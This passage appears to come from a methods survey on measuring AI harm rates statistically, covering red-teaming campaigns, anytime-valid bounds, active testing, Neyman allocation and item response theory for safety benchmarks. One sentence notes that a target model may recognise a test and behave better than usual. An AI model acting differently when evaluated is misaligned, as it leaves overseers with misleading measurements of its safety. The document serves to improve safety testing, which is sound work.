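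The calculation also assumes that the two models answer different prompts. If both answered the same prompts and the new model failed only where the old one also failed, about 1,350 prompts would be enough to detect the halving with 80% power. Using the same prompts would reduce the number needed by almost nothing if the two models failed on entirely different ones. Most pairs of models from one developer probably fall between these two cases, so 3,679 is a cautious figure for comparing them.

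### Why a campaign counts as one trial

These formulas count independent tests, but the messages in a red-teaming campaign aren't independent. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one test. A second test requires a different expert, or an automated attacker restarted with a new random seed, who uses nothing from the first test.

Clean results are much less impressive when the sample size is the number of campaigns. If 20 independent campaigns all fail to break a model, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate of such campaigns is still 14%.

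A failed campaign can nevertheless be strong evidence if the attack separates unsafe models from safe ones. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign breaks an unsafe model and q₀ the probability that it breaks an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio for n failed campaigns is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n. Kaur gives these illustrative cases:

| q₁ | q₀ | Failed campaigns | Odds of an unsafe model multiplied by |
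|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 1 |

The attack success rate against unsafe models is 90% in every row, but the evidence of safety from a failed attack ranges from strong to none. An attack that breaks almost every model is good for finding failures, but when it doesn't break a particular model, that may just be bad luck. When the elevated harm rate is 0.1%, one failed campaign of the kind in the first row shifts the odds as much as about 4,400 clean prompts. The campaign may not save money, since 4,400 responses from Sol cost about $40, less than an hour of an expert's time at the rate assumed earlier. The better reason to run it is that it tests resistance to a determined attacker.

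Testers can estimate q₁ by running the same attack on a model known to produce the harmful output. Developers routinely build such models, but Kaur reports that they almost never publish how often the attack succeeds against them. The estimate will be too high if the target model recognizes the test and behaves better than usual. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. A tester who can only put an upper limit on q₀ can still calculate the minimum evidence of safety that a failed campaign provides.

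### Related prompts and repeated responses

Prompts in a fixed set can also be related. Test writers often make many prompts from one template or reword the same request, and a model that refuses one version will often refuse the others. The design effect measures how much this increases the variance of the estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With groups of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts are worth about 294 independent ones.

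The same formula covers repeated responses to one prompt. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name in their answers, collected 20 responses to each of 120 prompts. With a ρ of 0.258, the 2,400 responses were worth about 407 independent ones. Having the judge rate the same response repeatedly can add even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found in one set of tests that ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

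When a safety test finds no failures, correlation between prompts raises the upper bound on the failure rate. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of ten with a within-group correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 274 and the bound would rise from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%. This calculation is approximate, and Kaur recommends a model that represents the correlation directly, such as the beta-binomial.

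The tester can't estimate ρ from a test in which every response was harmless, because there is no variation to divide between and within groups. The estimate has to come from earlier results, and *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) gives some evidence that this can work. On a set of maths problems, the standard deviation of a 100-problem score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten. Predictions of this increase based on pilot data from 15 other questions were typically almost exact, though individual predictions were off by up to 16%. Predictions were also accurate on a coding benchmark, but safety prompts may not behave as predictably, particularly when failures are rare.

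Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how easily failure rates per prompt and per response can be confused. Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts and reported four cases in which it gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The failure rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and didn't report how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, between four and 20 responses could have been harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%.

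The missing rate matters most for deployment because users receive individual responses. In a preliminary review of nine documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one binary harm result with an exact numerator and denominator. None of them reported how strongly the results were correlated.

### Why looking early breaks an ordinary interval

So far, the tester has chosen the number of tests in advance. Ordinary bounds are invalid if the tester instead watches the results and stops as soon as they support a claim.

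Suppose a tester plans to certify that a model's harm rate is below 1% if 299 tests produce no harmful response. One response is harmful, so the tester extends the test to 473 responses, the number required by a plan that allows one harmful response. If a second response is harmful, the tester extends the test again to 628, the number required by a plan that allows two. Used alone, each plan would wrongly certify a model with a 1% harm rate at most 5% of the time. A tester who moves from one plan to the next will wrongly certify such a model 9.3% of the time, because it gets three chances to pass.

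Checking the results more often raises the error rate. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) reports simulations in which the error rate was more than twice its intended level after 10,000 observations. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that, under typical conditions, a tester who has no limit on the number of tests and stops only when an ordinary test gives a significant result is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

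Anytime-valid methods fix this by controlling the chance of an error at any point during the test. One way to construct them uses imaginary bets. The tester starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the harm rate is 1% or more, at odds that give no expected profit if the hypothesis is true. In that case, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, however long the betting continues. The tester can therefore check the balance after every response and reject the hypothesis once the balance reaches $20. The running balance is an example of an e-process.

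A simple bet uses the likelihood ratio between the 1% rate and a lower rate that the tester thinks plausible. If that rate is 0.1%, each harmless response multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99 ≈ 1.009, and each harmful one multiplies it by 0.1. After 332 harmless responses, the tester has $20 and can stop. This is only 33 more tests than the fixed plan requires. The tester can also continue after a harmful response, although each one adds about 254 tests. If the tester bets on a rate of 0.5%, a harmful response only halves the money, but reaching $20 takes 595 tests even with no harmful responses.

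We can build a confidence sequence by making the same kind of bet against every possible harm rate and keeping the rates against which the money has stayed below $20. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define a confidence sequence as a series of ranges that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value. An ordinary interval is guaranteed to contain the true value with that probability only if the number of tests is fixed beforehand.

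When harm is rare, the number of tests needed depends heavily on the method. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a general bound that adds √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)) to the observed rate, where n is the number of tests and δ is the allowed chance of error. After 520 clean tests with δ = 0.05, this gives an upper limit of 7.6%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 32,000 clean tests, compared with 332 for the bet. Both methods are valid, but the general bound does not account for the small variance of a low harm rate.

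### Auditing with adaptive tests

Betting can also give a valid conclusion when the tester chooses each test based on earlier results. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026), an auditor looks for a subgroup of inputs on which a model performs below a set standard. Each subgroup must make up at least a given share of all inputs. The auditor can switch between subgroups at any time but must draw each test at random from the chosen one.

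The audit tests two opposing hypotheses. The first is that the model meets the standard on every sufficiently large subgroup. The second is that the audit strategy will find a failing subgroup within a set budget. Rejecting the first shows that the model fails the standard on at least one such subgroup, while rejecting the second means that it has passed this particular audit.

Finding a failure can take very few tests. In the invented pool from earlier, 2% of prompts concern a risky topic, and 40% of responses to them are harmful. If the standard requires a harm rate of at most 1% in every subgroup of that size, an auditor who bets on a rate of 40% multiplies the money by 40 for each harmful response and by 0.61 for each harmless one. Two harmful responses in the first ten tests are enough to reject the claim that the model meets the standard.

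Passing a model takes longer than failing one. Zhou and colleagues prove that an anytime-valid method with a 5% error rate has at most a 5% chance of correctly passing a model before the budget runs out. A long run of good results doesn't justify stopping early, because the next test might still find a failure.

The method was tested on science questions with artificially added failures and on a system that extracts social information from clinical notes. An auditor who already knew where the added failures were could reject the model's hypothesis after 15 to 25 observations. On the clinical notes, the system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weaker categories.

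Less capable auditors often passed models that had failures. These passes were statistically correct because the audits had found no failures, but a reader could easily mistake them for proof that the model was robust. Zhou and colleagues also stress that tests chosen this way can't estimate average performance. Neither experiment involved attacks. A red teamer who writes a special prompt isn't drawing at random from a subgroup of known size, so applying the method to red teaming would require a way to define that size.

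### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

A tester who wants an estimate rather than a pass or fail can stop once it is precise enough. The UK AI Security Institute's open-source tool for this, optstop, tracks a credible interval, the range that contains the true rate with a given probability if the tool's statistical model is right. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes two stopping rules:

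1. Precision: stop when the interval is narrower than a set width, by default five percentage points.
2. Stabilization: stop when more data has largely ceased to narrow the interval, even if it is still wider than the target.

The tool applies these rules both to repeated responses to one prompt and to the whole set. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, it requires stronger evidence of stabilization and a narrower interval, to avoid missing rare successes. It multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the interval has to be narrower than one percentage point.

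Pilditch tested optstop on nine combinations of scoring type and performance level, almost all with 200 prompts and ten responses to each. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials, with scores that differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 percentage points on average. The largest savings came from continuous scores. For yes-or-no scores, which most safety tests use, it would have saved between 59% and 84%.

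The savings depend partly on how many tests were originally planned. At a success rate of 5%, about 360 independent tests are enough for a 97% interval five percentage points wide, but 2,000 were planned. Pilditch also found that fixed samples of the same size as optstop's gave scores close to those from the full run. The main benefit of optstop is that testers don't have to know the right sample size beforehand.

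None of this shows how well the tool works on adversarial safety tests. AISI's post lists MATH (mathematics), GPQA Diamond (science) and WritingBench (writing) as test benchmarks, and the paper adds MMLU (general knowledge). The lowest success rate in the nine tests was about 5%, so the extra caution below 1% was never applied.

Pilditch tested this extra caution separately on synthetic data. In one case with a true rate of 0.65%, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7% without the extra caution, but ran for 910 trials and estimated 0.8% with it. However, the caution applied in this experiment whenever the estimate was below 10%. The default threshold is 1%, so an early estimate of 2.7% might not have triggered it.

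A safety tester would have to change several settings. The tool adds extra caution only for low scores, so harmful responses must count as 1. A tester who recorded safe responses as 1 would get a score near 100% and no extra caution. The default interval width is also too large for a harm rate of 2%, since it would allow an interval such as 0.5% to 5.5%. The model also sets a minimum rate of 0.25% for every prompt, so no number of tests can establish a harm rate below that.

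The interval may be too narrow. In one set of simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to limited data and notes that the rule guarantees the interval's width, not its accuracy. Bayesian methods like this one allow a tester to stop at any time, but their error control assumes that the whole model is correct (*Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain*, 2016). Bets like those described above don't need a correct prior, which makes them a better basis for certifying that a harm rate is below a limit.

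Testers can check optstop on their own data before relying on it. It can analyse a completed evaluation, or run alongside a full one and record where it would have stopped. Developers with results from earlier safety tests could use the first option to see how often optstop would have stopped before the first harmful response, without running new tests.

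## Active testing: choosing which prompts to label

Even with a good stopping rule, a tester can waste many labels before the test ends. When harm is rare, a random sample consists almost entirely of harmless responses, and each new one adds little. Active testing chooses which prompts to label using a surrogate, a model that takes little compute and predicts how the target model will score on a prompt. It then corrects the estimate to account for some prompts being more likely to be chosen than others. In the running example, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity can save at most 27% of the labels if raters label a random sample, but up to 80% if the tester also uses the judge to choose the sample.

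### From predictions to an estimate

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, developed the procedure for evaluating ordinary predictive models. In a safety test it would run as follows:

1. The tester draws a pool of N prompts from the distribution D.
2. For each unlabelled prompt, the surrogate predicts the probability s that the target's response is harmful.
3. The tester turns these predictions into selection probabilities, which are higher for uncertain cases and likely failures but never zero.
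4. The tester draws one prompt at random with these probabilities, and a rater labels the response.
5. If retraining is affordable, the surrogate learns from the new label. The tester then returns to step 2, until M prompts have labels.
6. The tester takes a weighted average of the labels.

The calibrated judge from the running example is a simple surrogate, with s = 0.31 for a flagged response and 0.001 for an unflagged one. It takes responses as input, so the target has to answer every prompt in the pool first. A surrogate that uses only prompts will usually be less accurate, but the target then has to answer only the prompts the tester selects. This reduction matters when the target is an agent whose responses cost more than their labels.

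The weights correct for the uneven choice of prompts, as in the earlier example with a risky topic. In the simplest version, the tester draws each prompt from the full pool of N prompts, and a prompt with label ℓ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and selection probability q contributes ℓ/(Nq). The prompt has a chance q of being drawn, so its average contribution is q × ℓ/(Nq) = ℓ/N, which is its share of the pool's harm rate. Because q cancels, the estimate is right on average however bad the surrogate's predictions are.

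In practice, a tester has no reason to label the same prompt twice, and the selection probabilities change as the pool shrinks. Kossen and colleagues therefore use the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE), which came from research on choosing training data:

LURE = (1/M) × the sum of v_m·ℓ_m over the M labels,

v_m = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)·q_m) − 1].

Here ℓ_m is the label from step m, and q_m is the probability that the tester chose that prompt from the N − m + 1 still unlabelled. At each step, the tester could estimate the total harm in the pool by adding the labels from earlier steps to ℓ_m / q_m, which estimates the total harm from the prompts that were still unlabelled. Each of these M estimates is right on average. LURE is a weighted average of them, divided by N, with slightly more weight on later steps because less of the pool is then unknown.

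If every remaining prompt is equally likely to be chosen, all the weights are 1 and LURE is the plain average. With a pool of 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, the first prompt chosen gets a weight of 0.11 if its probability of being chosen was ten times the uniform probability, and 9.9 if it was a tenth of it.

### Which probabilities to use

A tester who knew every label could choose prompts in proportion to their labels and get the exact harm rate from a single draw. Kossen and colleagues approximate this by choosing prompts in proportion to the mean of the surrogate's predicted loss. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses the root mean square instead. For a harmful-or-harmless verdict, the mean is s and the root mean square is √s.

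The square root makes a large difference when harm is rare. In the running example, choosing in proportion to s sends 90% of the labels to flagged responses but needs as many labels as random sampling. Out of 1,000 labels, only 100 go to unflagged responses. In about one test in ten, those 100 include a harmful response, which raises the estimate by almost a percentage point. Choosing in proportion to √s sends 34% of the labels to flagged responses and needs about 4.6 times fewer labels than random sampling.

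As in this example, the first rule gives no gain whenever the labels are yes-or-no and the surrogate's probabilities are accurate and above zero. Kossen and colleagues did save labels when they used their rule to estimate accuracy, another yes-or-no measure, possibly because their surrogate's probabilities were not exact.

### What a bad surrogate costs

Even with a bad surrogate, the weights keep the estimate correct on average over many repetitions of the test, but a tester who runs it once can still get a large error. Suppose the surrogate makes a harmful response a tenth as likely to be chosen as it would be under uniform sampling, and the tester still chooses it as one of 100 responses to label. That response alone adds 9.9 percentage points to the estimate. Most tests will miss such responses and come out too low, while a few will come out far too high.

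A minimum selection probability limits how large the weights can get. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) raise any probability below a tenth of the uniform probability to that level, so no weight exceeds about ten. A higher minimum would be safer but bring the method closer to uniform random sampling.

With good surrogates, Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the image datasets Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about half as many on the harder CIFAR-100. The surrogate didn't have to be more accurate than the target. In one experiment, using the target as its own surrogate did worse than random sampling because the target was confident about some of its worst mistakes. A random forest, a much simpler model, did best because it made different mistakes. This suggests that a safety tester should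 be wary of a surrogate from the target's model family, since both may miss the same harms.

### Averaging the predictions instead

Active surrogate estimators, which Kossen and colleagues proposed in 2022, do away with the weights. The labels only train the surrogate, and the estimate is the average of its predictions over the whole pool:

ASE = (1/N) × the sum of s over all N prompts.

No label enters this average directly, so a rater's mistake can't receive a weight of ten. The tester can also choose prompts without randomness. The researchers' selection rule, expected weighted disagreement, picks prompts whose labels would reduce the surrogate's uncertainty, and favours prompts with a large expected loss.

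In the hardest test, the target model had been trained on handwritten digits without any sevens, and then had to classify all ten digits. Choosing images by expected loss meant labelling almost only sevens, after which the surrogate stopped improving on the other digits. The new rule selected mainly sevens at first and then shifted to other digits, and its estimates were more accurate than those from LURE or random sampling. In another experiment, where the test images resembled the training images, a surrogate that had seen no test labels gave better estimates than LURE did with up to 50 labels.

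But nothing corrects the estimate if the surrogate is wrong. At the start of the digit experiment, less than 0.1% of the error came from the pool's limited size and the choice of surrogate type. The rest came from what the surrogate had not learned. When the researchers stopped retraining it on the digits, both ASE and LURE performed poorly.

For a safety tester, the danger is a new kind of harm that the surrogate doesn't recognize. Suppose a new model has the running example's 1% harm rate plus another 1% of harmful responses that the judge never flags. A surrogate that still used the old probabilities would give an estimate of about 1% instead of 2%, even with a larger pool. LURE would be right on average, because raters would still see some of the unflagged responses. New models and attacks keep producing new kinds of harm, so LURE is the safer default unless the tester can keep retraining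 the surrogate.

### Cheap surrogates for language models

Repeatedly retraining a large language model during a test would take a lot of compute, as would running a large target on the whole pool. Berrada and colleagues reduced the compute in three ways. First, they made the surrogate by in-context learning, putting labelled examples in a model's prompt instead of training it. They used 50 examples for most tasks and never updated the surrogate during the test. Second, they used surrogates smaller than the target, such as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to test the 70-billion-parameter version. Third, they showed that the tester can choose prompts by the surrogate's uncertainty alone, so the target only has to answer the selected prompts.

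They tested the method on five text-classification tasks: classifying sentiment in film reviews, classifying sentiment in financial news, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, recognizing hate speech, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. In the main experiment, which left out MMLU, the squared error of the estimates was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random sampling, with a median reduction of 32%. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so at the median the method needs about a third fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same error.

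These gains were for estimates of log loss, which depends on how much probability the target gives to the correct answer. Log loss varies smoothly from one input to the next, so it gives a surrogate more to predict than a yes-or-no verdict does. The fixed surrogates also worked much better with LURE than with ASE, which did well in only one of the comparisons.

The hate-speech task is the closest to safety testing, though the target only classified sentences from a white-supremacist forum, 11% of which were hate speech. With 100 labels, and when the target and surrogate had both seen examples, active testing's squared error for the larger Llama ranged from 12% lower than random sampling's to 14% higher, depending on the surrogate. For the smaller Llama, it was 18% to 36% lower. The scores from the surrogate that did worst on the larger Llama had a correlation of only 0.15 with the target's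 actual loss. This problem will probably grow as targets improve, because a strong model's remaining mistakes are harder for a weak one to predict.

Wrong labels caused a much worse failure. On the film reviews, using the larger Llama to test itself gave 3.4 times the squared error of random sampling after 400 labels. Berrada and colleagues looked at the 45 reviews that the target had got most badly wrong and found that 75% had incorrect labels. The surrogate's predictions had matched the target's on many of these reviews, so they had low selection probabilities and large weights. Removing the reviews with the highest losses fixed the problem. A safety tester can't simply remove examples with surprising labels, because some of them will be the failures the test is meant to find.

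### Error bars from a single run

A tester who runs active testing once needs to know how far off the estimate might be. Berrada and colleagues repeatedly resample the run's weighted losses, with replacement, and average each sample. They estimate the error from the spread of these averages and put a 95% range around that estimate. The range contained the true error 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels.

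The method has no theoretical guarantee, because it treats the weighted losses as independent when the choice of each prompt can depend on earlier ones. It also can't account for harm that the sample missed. If everything in the sample is labeled harmless, every resampled average is zero, and so is the estimated error.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues derive confidence intervals for LURE that become accurate as the number of labels grows, provided that no remaining prompt's selection probability is too small. They also bring in the idea behind prediction-powered inference. A proxy, which in a safety test would be the judge, scores the whole pool, and the tester replaces each label ℓ in LURE with

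ℓ − λ(g − ḡ),

where g is the judge's verdict on that response and ḡ is its average verdict over the pool. The subtracted term averages zero over the pool, so for a fixed λ the estimate remains right on average. The selection probabilities then favour responses on which the label is likely to differ from what the judge's verdict implies.

With a budget of 500 labels, this method usually gave more accurate estimates than LURE, ASE or random sampling. On two image datasets, random sampling beat plain LURE, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. This method did better there because the proxy had already accounted for part of the variation. It hasn't had a comparable trial on language models. The researchers suggest fixing λ at 1 or 0.5, which assumes that the proxy's scores vary about as much as the labels do. The best λ for the judge in the running example was only 0.31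 under random labelling.

### Dividing labels between groups

Testers can avoid giving each response its own weight by sorting the pool into groups and sampling at random within each group. If group h makes up a share W_h of the pool, its labels have a standard deviation of σ_h, and the tester buys m_h of them, the variance of the estimate is

the sum of W_h²σ_h²/m_h over all groups.

One more label in group h reduces the variance by about W_h²σ_h²/m_h². The best division makes this reduction equal in every group, since otherwise moving a label from one group to another would help. W_hσ_h/m_h must therefore be the same everywhere, which means that

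m_h is proportional to W_h × σ_h.

This rule is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It sends more labels to large groups and to groups whose labels vary a lot. For yes-or-no labels, σ = √(r(1 − r)), where r is the group's harm rate. The judge's verdicts in the running example give two groups:

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses (W) | 2.88% | 97.12% |
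| Harm rate (r) | 31.25% | 0.10% |
| Standard deviation (σ) | 0.464 | 0.032 |
| W × σ | 0.013 | 0.031 |
| Share of labels | 30% | 70% |

Raters should therefore use 30% of their labels on the 2.88% of responses that the judge flagged. If the tester then weights the flagged and unflagged groups by their shares of the pool, 1,000 labels give a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for random sampling. This method reaches 0.31 with about 200 labels, a fifth as many as random sampling needs.

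Active testing also saves money. Generating 10,000 responses with GPT-6.2 Sol and judging them with GPT-6 Luna costs about $92, and 200 crowd labels at $1 each bring the total to about $292. Labelling 1,000 random responses would cost about $1,009 for almost the same precision.

This calculation assumes that the judge is as good as the tester believes and that the raters are right. The next table shows how many labels would match 1,000 labels on randomly chosen prompts, with the 30% allocation in every row but the first.

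| Situation | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Labels in proportion to group size | 726 |
| Neyman allocation, everything as assumed | 200 |
| Judge's sensitivity is really 50% | 733 |
| Raters miss 5% of harmful responses and wrongly mark 1% of harmless ones | 799 |

If the sensitivity is really 50%, the gain falls from five times to about 1.4 times, because half of the harm is then in the unflagged group, where finding it takes many more labels. Even the best allocation for that judge, which gives 12.5% of labels to flagged responses, would raise the gain to only about 1.6 times. Rater errors reduce the gain even more, because false alarms in the huge unflagged group add more variation than the real harm there does. Checking harmful verdicts a second time is therefore even more worthwhile than under random sampling.

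The fivefold saving applies to the standard error, not to an upper bound on the harm rate. When 140 of the 200 labels go to unflagged responses, there is an 87% chance that none of those 140 is harmful. If none is, the 95% upper bound on the group's harm rate is 2.1%, so the unflagged responses alone could still contain twice as much harm as the whole pool does in this example. With 1,000 random labels, ten of them harmful, the upper bound is about 1.7%. A tester who wants to certify that a model's harm rate is below a limit needs enough labels in the unflagged group to lower this bound sufficiently, even if that is more than Neyman allocation would assign.

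### Models that write full answers

In Berrada and colleagues' tests, the target's answer was a single token. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that LURE lost its advantage when models wrote longer answers. They first chose questions by the surrogate's average uncertainty per token, and did no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks. One reason is that a model can be uncertain about the wording of an answer but not its content.

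They then tried semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty about meaning. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the program groups answers that mean the same thing. If P(c) is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

−1 × the sum of P(c) × ln P(c).

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, while an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. LURE with this signal still did no better than random sampling. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the weights, which become large when the surrogate is confident about a question that is difficult for the target.

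They still use semantic entropy, but to sort the questions into five groups, one of which holds all the questions with zero entropy. Neyman allocation requires the target's standard deviation in each group, which is unknown before labelling. They estimate it from the surrogate as √(a(1 − a)) + 0.75, where a is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. Adding 0.75 keeps groups where the surrogate's answers all agree from getting too few labels. Random sampling within each group keeps the overall estimate right on average.

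With 70 labels, the squared error was up to 28% lower than with random sampling. The label savings at equal precision were modest but consistent:

| Benchmark | Random sampling | Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 200 | 144 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, mostly science) | 340 | 266 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 30 | 22 |
| MMBench (questions about images) | 80 | 68 |

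A better estimate of the standard deviations would hardly have helped. On MMLU-Redux, the method reduced squared error by an average of 16%, while the best possible allocation for the same groups reduced it by 17%. At one budget, the method appeared to beat the best possible allocation by five points, presumably because of simulation noise, so small differences between methods don't mean much here.

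The gains are far below the fivefold saving in the running example because wrong answers are common and spread across the groups. A group with a 20% error rate has a standard deviation of 0.40 and one with a 50% error rate has 0.50, so they need similar numbers of labels per question. In the running example, the standard deviations for flagged and unflagged responses differ by a factor of 14. Neyman allocation could therefore work better for rare, concentrated harm than for exam questions, provided that the judge finds most of the harm. The researchers' offset of 0.75 would be too cautious in that case, because it would send only 4.4% of the labels to flagged responses and reduce the gain from fivefold to about twofold.

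### What changes with open-ended answers

Liu and colleagues used only benchmarks whose answers a program can extract and check, and they leave open-ended generation as an unsolved problem. One difficulty is telling whether a method works. Researchers can compare an exam estimate with the true score on the full pool, but the "true" harm rate in a safety test depends on fallible verdicts. A half-point improvement from better sampling would be undetectable beside the much larger swings that Zhang got just by rewording the judge's instructions.

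Semantic entropy is also a poor guide to harm. A surrogate may answer a request for a poem with ten different poems, which are harmless but have high entropy. If it gives the same instructions for making a weapon ten times, the entropy is zero. A tester could instead group the surrogate's answers by whether a judge considers them harmful. But if a prompt has a 1% chance of a harmful response, all ten answers will be harmless about 90% of the time, and the prompt will look safe.

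A small surrogate may not have the same weaknesses as the target. In the late-2025 Arena competition, a surrogate as weak as Qwen3 VL would have selected many attacks for labeling that Claude Opus 4.5 resists. So a judge that reads the target's responses is probably a better guide than a small model that predicts them, even though the target must then respond to every prompt in the pool.

With adaptive attacks, there is no pool of prompts to choose from before the attack begins, but a tester can run the attacks first and treat the finished conversations as the pool. The judge sorts them into flagged and unflagged, and raters label a random sample from each group. This reduces the number of labels needed but not the number of model responses, so it helps most when experts have to read long conversations.

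## Surrogates built from other models' results

Testers can build a surrogate from other models' results instead of using a small model that imitates the target. Researchers often run the same prompts on dozens of models, and those results can help predict what a new model will do, because models tend to fail on the same prompts. In the late-2025 Arena competition, for example, attacks that had broken the most robust model often worked on the others. If a new model resists an attack that breaks almost every other model, it will probably resist weaker attacks too, so a tester can use one response to help predict the results of many other prompts.

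### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who have answered different questions. In a safety test the models are the students, the prompts are the questions, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The version that safety researchers mostly use gives the chance of a safe response as

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

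Here θ is the model's ability, and b and a are the prompt's difficulty and discrimination. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Discrimination determines how quickly the chance rises as ability increases past that point.

Researchers estimate the difficulty and discrimination of each prompt from past results. For a new model, only the ability is then unknown. The best prompt for measuring it is the one with the most Fisher information,

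I = a²P(1 − P).

If the current estimate of a model's ability is 0, a prompt with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2 has an information value of 1. If the prompt's discrimination were 0.5, the value would be 0.06. If its discrimination were 2 but its difficulty were −3, the model would almost certainly respond safely, and the value would be 0.01. A tester would need about 100 of these easy prompts to learn as much as from one with a difficulty of 0.

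Computerized adaptive testing uses this to choose prompts one at a time:

1. The program starts with a guess at the new model's ability.
2. It runs the prompt with the most information at that ability.
3. It raises the estimate after a safe response and lowers it after a harmful one.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the budget runs out.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, also applies the formula to attacks, with θ as a model's resistance and b as the strength of an attack. A tester could keep a bank of attacks of known strength and choose suitable ones for each new model. The attacks themselves would stay fixed, so this wouldn't replace a red teamer who changes tactics during a conversation. According to the chapter, resistance may also be a different trait from accuracy, so a model with good exam results isn't necessarily hard to break.

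### How many prompts a ranking needs

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried adaptive testing on six safety benchmarks. They repeatedly set aside ten models, estimated the prompts' difficulty and discrimination from the other models' results, and checked how well a short test reproduced the ten models' ranking on the full benchmark. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The table shows how many adaptively chosen prompts it took to reach a correlation of 0.90, and the correlation that the same number of random prompts achieved.

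| Benchmark | Prompts in full | Adaptive prompts needed | Correlation with as many random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | not reached with 3,000 | 0.97 |

In their ICML 2026 abstract, Spagliardi and colleagues report savings of at least 80% wherever a correlation above 0.90 is attainable, and up to 99.7% on AIR-Bench. The table's figure of six prompts comes from another version of the paper and would put the AIR-Bench saving at 99.9%.

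These savings are relative to running the whole benchmark, so they overstate what careful selection adds. On AIR-Bench, 38 random prompts gave a correlation of 0.93, a saving of 99.3% without item response theory. Random selection did about as well as adaptive selection on HarmBench. On SafetyBench, it reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 prompts, fewer than any other method needed. Much of the saving evidently arises because ranking models takes far fewer prompts than these benchmarks contain.

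A short test with a correlation of 0.90 can also misrank models. If it ranks one of ten models three places too high and orders the others correctly, the correlation is still 0.93. That error could matter a great deal to someone choosing between two of the models.

More importantly, a ranking doesn't show how high the harm rates are. Models with harm rates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% have the same ranking as models with rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. A developer can use a short test to see whether a new model is likely to rank above its predecessor, but needs another method to find out whether either is safe enough to release.

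### From ability to a score

One way to turn an ability into a score is to average P over every prompt in the benchmark. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, instead fitted a curve that predicts the score on the full benchmark from the estimated ability and the score on the short test. They used results from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks, with one response per prompt at a temperature of zero.

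On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, score estimates from ten adaptively chosen prompts had 18% to 34% less error than estimates from ten random prompts. With 25 prompts the advantage fell to between 4% and 21%, and with 50 prompts random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive choice therefore helps mainly when the test is very short, and such a test can't measure a low harm rate precisely. A fixed 25-prompt test of how strictly models refuse had a typical error of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for random prompts. This might be enough to notice that fine-tuning has badly damaged a model's refusals, but not to tell a harm rate of 1% from one of 2%.

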